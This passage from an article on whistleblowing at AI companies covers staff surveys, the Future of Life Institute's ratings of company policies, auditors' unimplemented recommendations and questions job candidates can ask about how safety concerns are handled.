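Outsiders can't get most of these records, so they rely on cruder measures, such as asking staff whether they know and trust the channels they are supposed to use. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal system. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. These findings come from interviews, which can't show how common the problem is.

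AIWI and Coventry University have since set up an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether people know of concerns someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare or rank the companies, so the results won't help a candidate choose between job offers.

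Impostors are hard to keep out of an anonymous survey. To screen for them, AIWI includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer and looks for contradictory responses. It promises to collect no metadata but also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that a nervous engineer might notice. Companies can also try to block outsiders from questioning their employees. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

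Companies can survey their own staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that at least 70 per cent of staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. For comparison, 61 per cent of the software practitioners in Olson and colleagues' study who had seen ethical issues at work felt that their opinions on those issues were valued, though that is different from feeling able to raise them without fear.

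A company could reach 70 per cent while the people who matter most are afraid. If only 34 per cent of a 100-person safety team agree but 74 per cent of the other 900 employees do, the overall figure is 70 per cent. A board member should therefore ask for results by team, as long as each team is large enough to keep individual answers anonymous. They should also ask what share of staff didn't reply, because frightened people may be the least likely to fill in the survey.

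Executives' impressions are a poor way to check whether a company listens to its engineers. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI, in which 90 per cent of the executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns about the technology. The headline suggests that staff were less comfortable than executives believed.

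### Ratings of whistleblowing policies

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute rated nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, including whether people could report anonymously and whether the policy protected contractors. It gave up to ten marks for each criterion.

| Company | Average mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
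| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 0.5 each |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 |

All nine companies scored zero for regularly measuring whether their system for raising concerns works and for watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. Records of these checks would be close to what a board most needs. But the institute also gave a zero when it found no information, so some companies may be doing these checks privately.

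High marks can also mislead. In November 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no set timelines for dealing with reports. It revised its policy the following January, and the institute then awarded it full marks for giving people feedback within three months. But the revised policy promises a 30-day update only for reports of misconduct, not for safety concerns. The institute seems to have been too harsh elsewhere. It gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although the company says its hotline allows this.

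A company can raise its score by rewriting a document or filling in the institute's questionnaire favourably. Google has not published a full whistleblowing policy, and its score relies heavily on its own answers. A formal policy may still have little to do with daily practice, or people may follow it without achieving its purpose. Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for both problems.

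The index's reviewers found that the way OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba treated people who spoke up did not match their policies. Meta got full marks for its list of banned forms of retaliation, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which is as hard to interpret as Company B's three concerns.

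AIWI considers publishing a whistleblowing policy the minimum and wants companies to publish results too, such as how many reports they received and resolved. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish whistleblowing statistics every year, according to the Future of Life Institute, so size and commercial secrecy are weak reasons for other companies not to.

For now, outsiders can learn what happened to only a few of the people who spoke up. AIWI has documented six named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, including the consequences they faced. A collection like this will make companies look worse than they are, because an engineer whose manager fixes the problem promptly has no reason to contact a journalist. It will also miss people who gave up quietly.

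### The survey of algorithm auditors

Auditors examine AI systems for faults such as bias, and some work for the company whose system they audit. Their experience is relevant because they have a formal role and a written report, which most engineers with a concern lack. Costanza-Chock and colleagues' *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) drew on interviews with ten industry leaders and an anonymous survey of 152 people who do such audits or work closely on them. Ali and colleagues report that 80% of the auditors surveyed had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

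It is easy to misread this as companies rejecting 80 per cent of recommendations. Suppose an auditor has made 20 recommendations in a career, and clients carry out each one with probability 0.92. The chance that they fail to carry out at least one is

*1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81*

So the survey result is consistent with companies implementing more than nine in ten recommendations, or far fewer if many of the auditors made only one or two. Some of the rejected recommendations were presumably bad.

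The share of recommendations that a company implements would be a better measure, but a company could raise it by persuading auditors to drop the difficult ones before the final report. An auditor who hopes to be hired again may drop them without being asked. A regulator should therefore also ask for the drafts, with a date and a reason for each refusal.

### Questions for a job interview

Job candidates can ask about safety concerns more freely than employees can, especially once they have an offer. Questions about particular events are harder to answer with general assurances.

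- To the hiring manager: What was the last safety concern from someone at my level that changed a plan, and what changed?
- To the hiring manager: Which concern did you recently turn down, and what reason did you give?
- To a future colleague: If our manager rejected a concern, where would you take it next? Has anyone on the team done that?
- To a future colleague: When did a safety problem last delay a release, and who made the decision?
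- To someone on the safety team: Which of your recommendations has the company not carried out?
- To the recruiter: Can I read the whistleblowing policy, the confidentiality agreement and any exit agreement before I sign?
- To a former employee: What is the last person who raised a serious concern doing now?

Companies can prepare a good story for the first question, so it helps to ask two people separately and compare their answers. Interviewers may have to leave out technical details, but they can usually say roughly when something happened and how long the response took. A manager who has never turned down a concern probably hasn't heard many. The policy's score matters much less if a future colleague has to guess where to take a concern.
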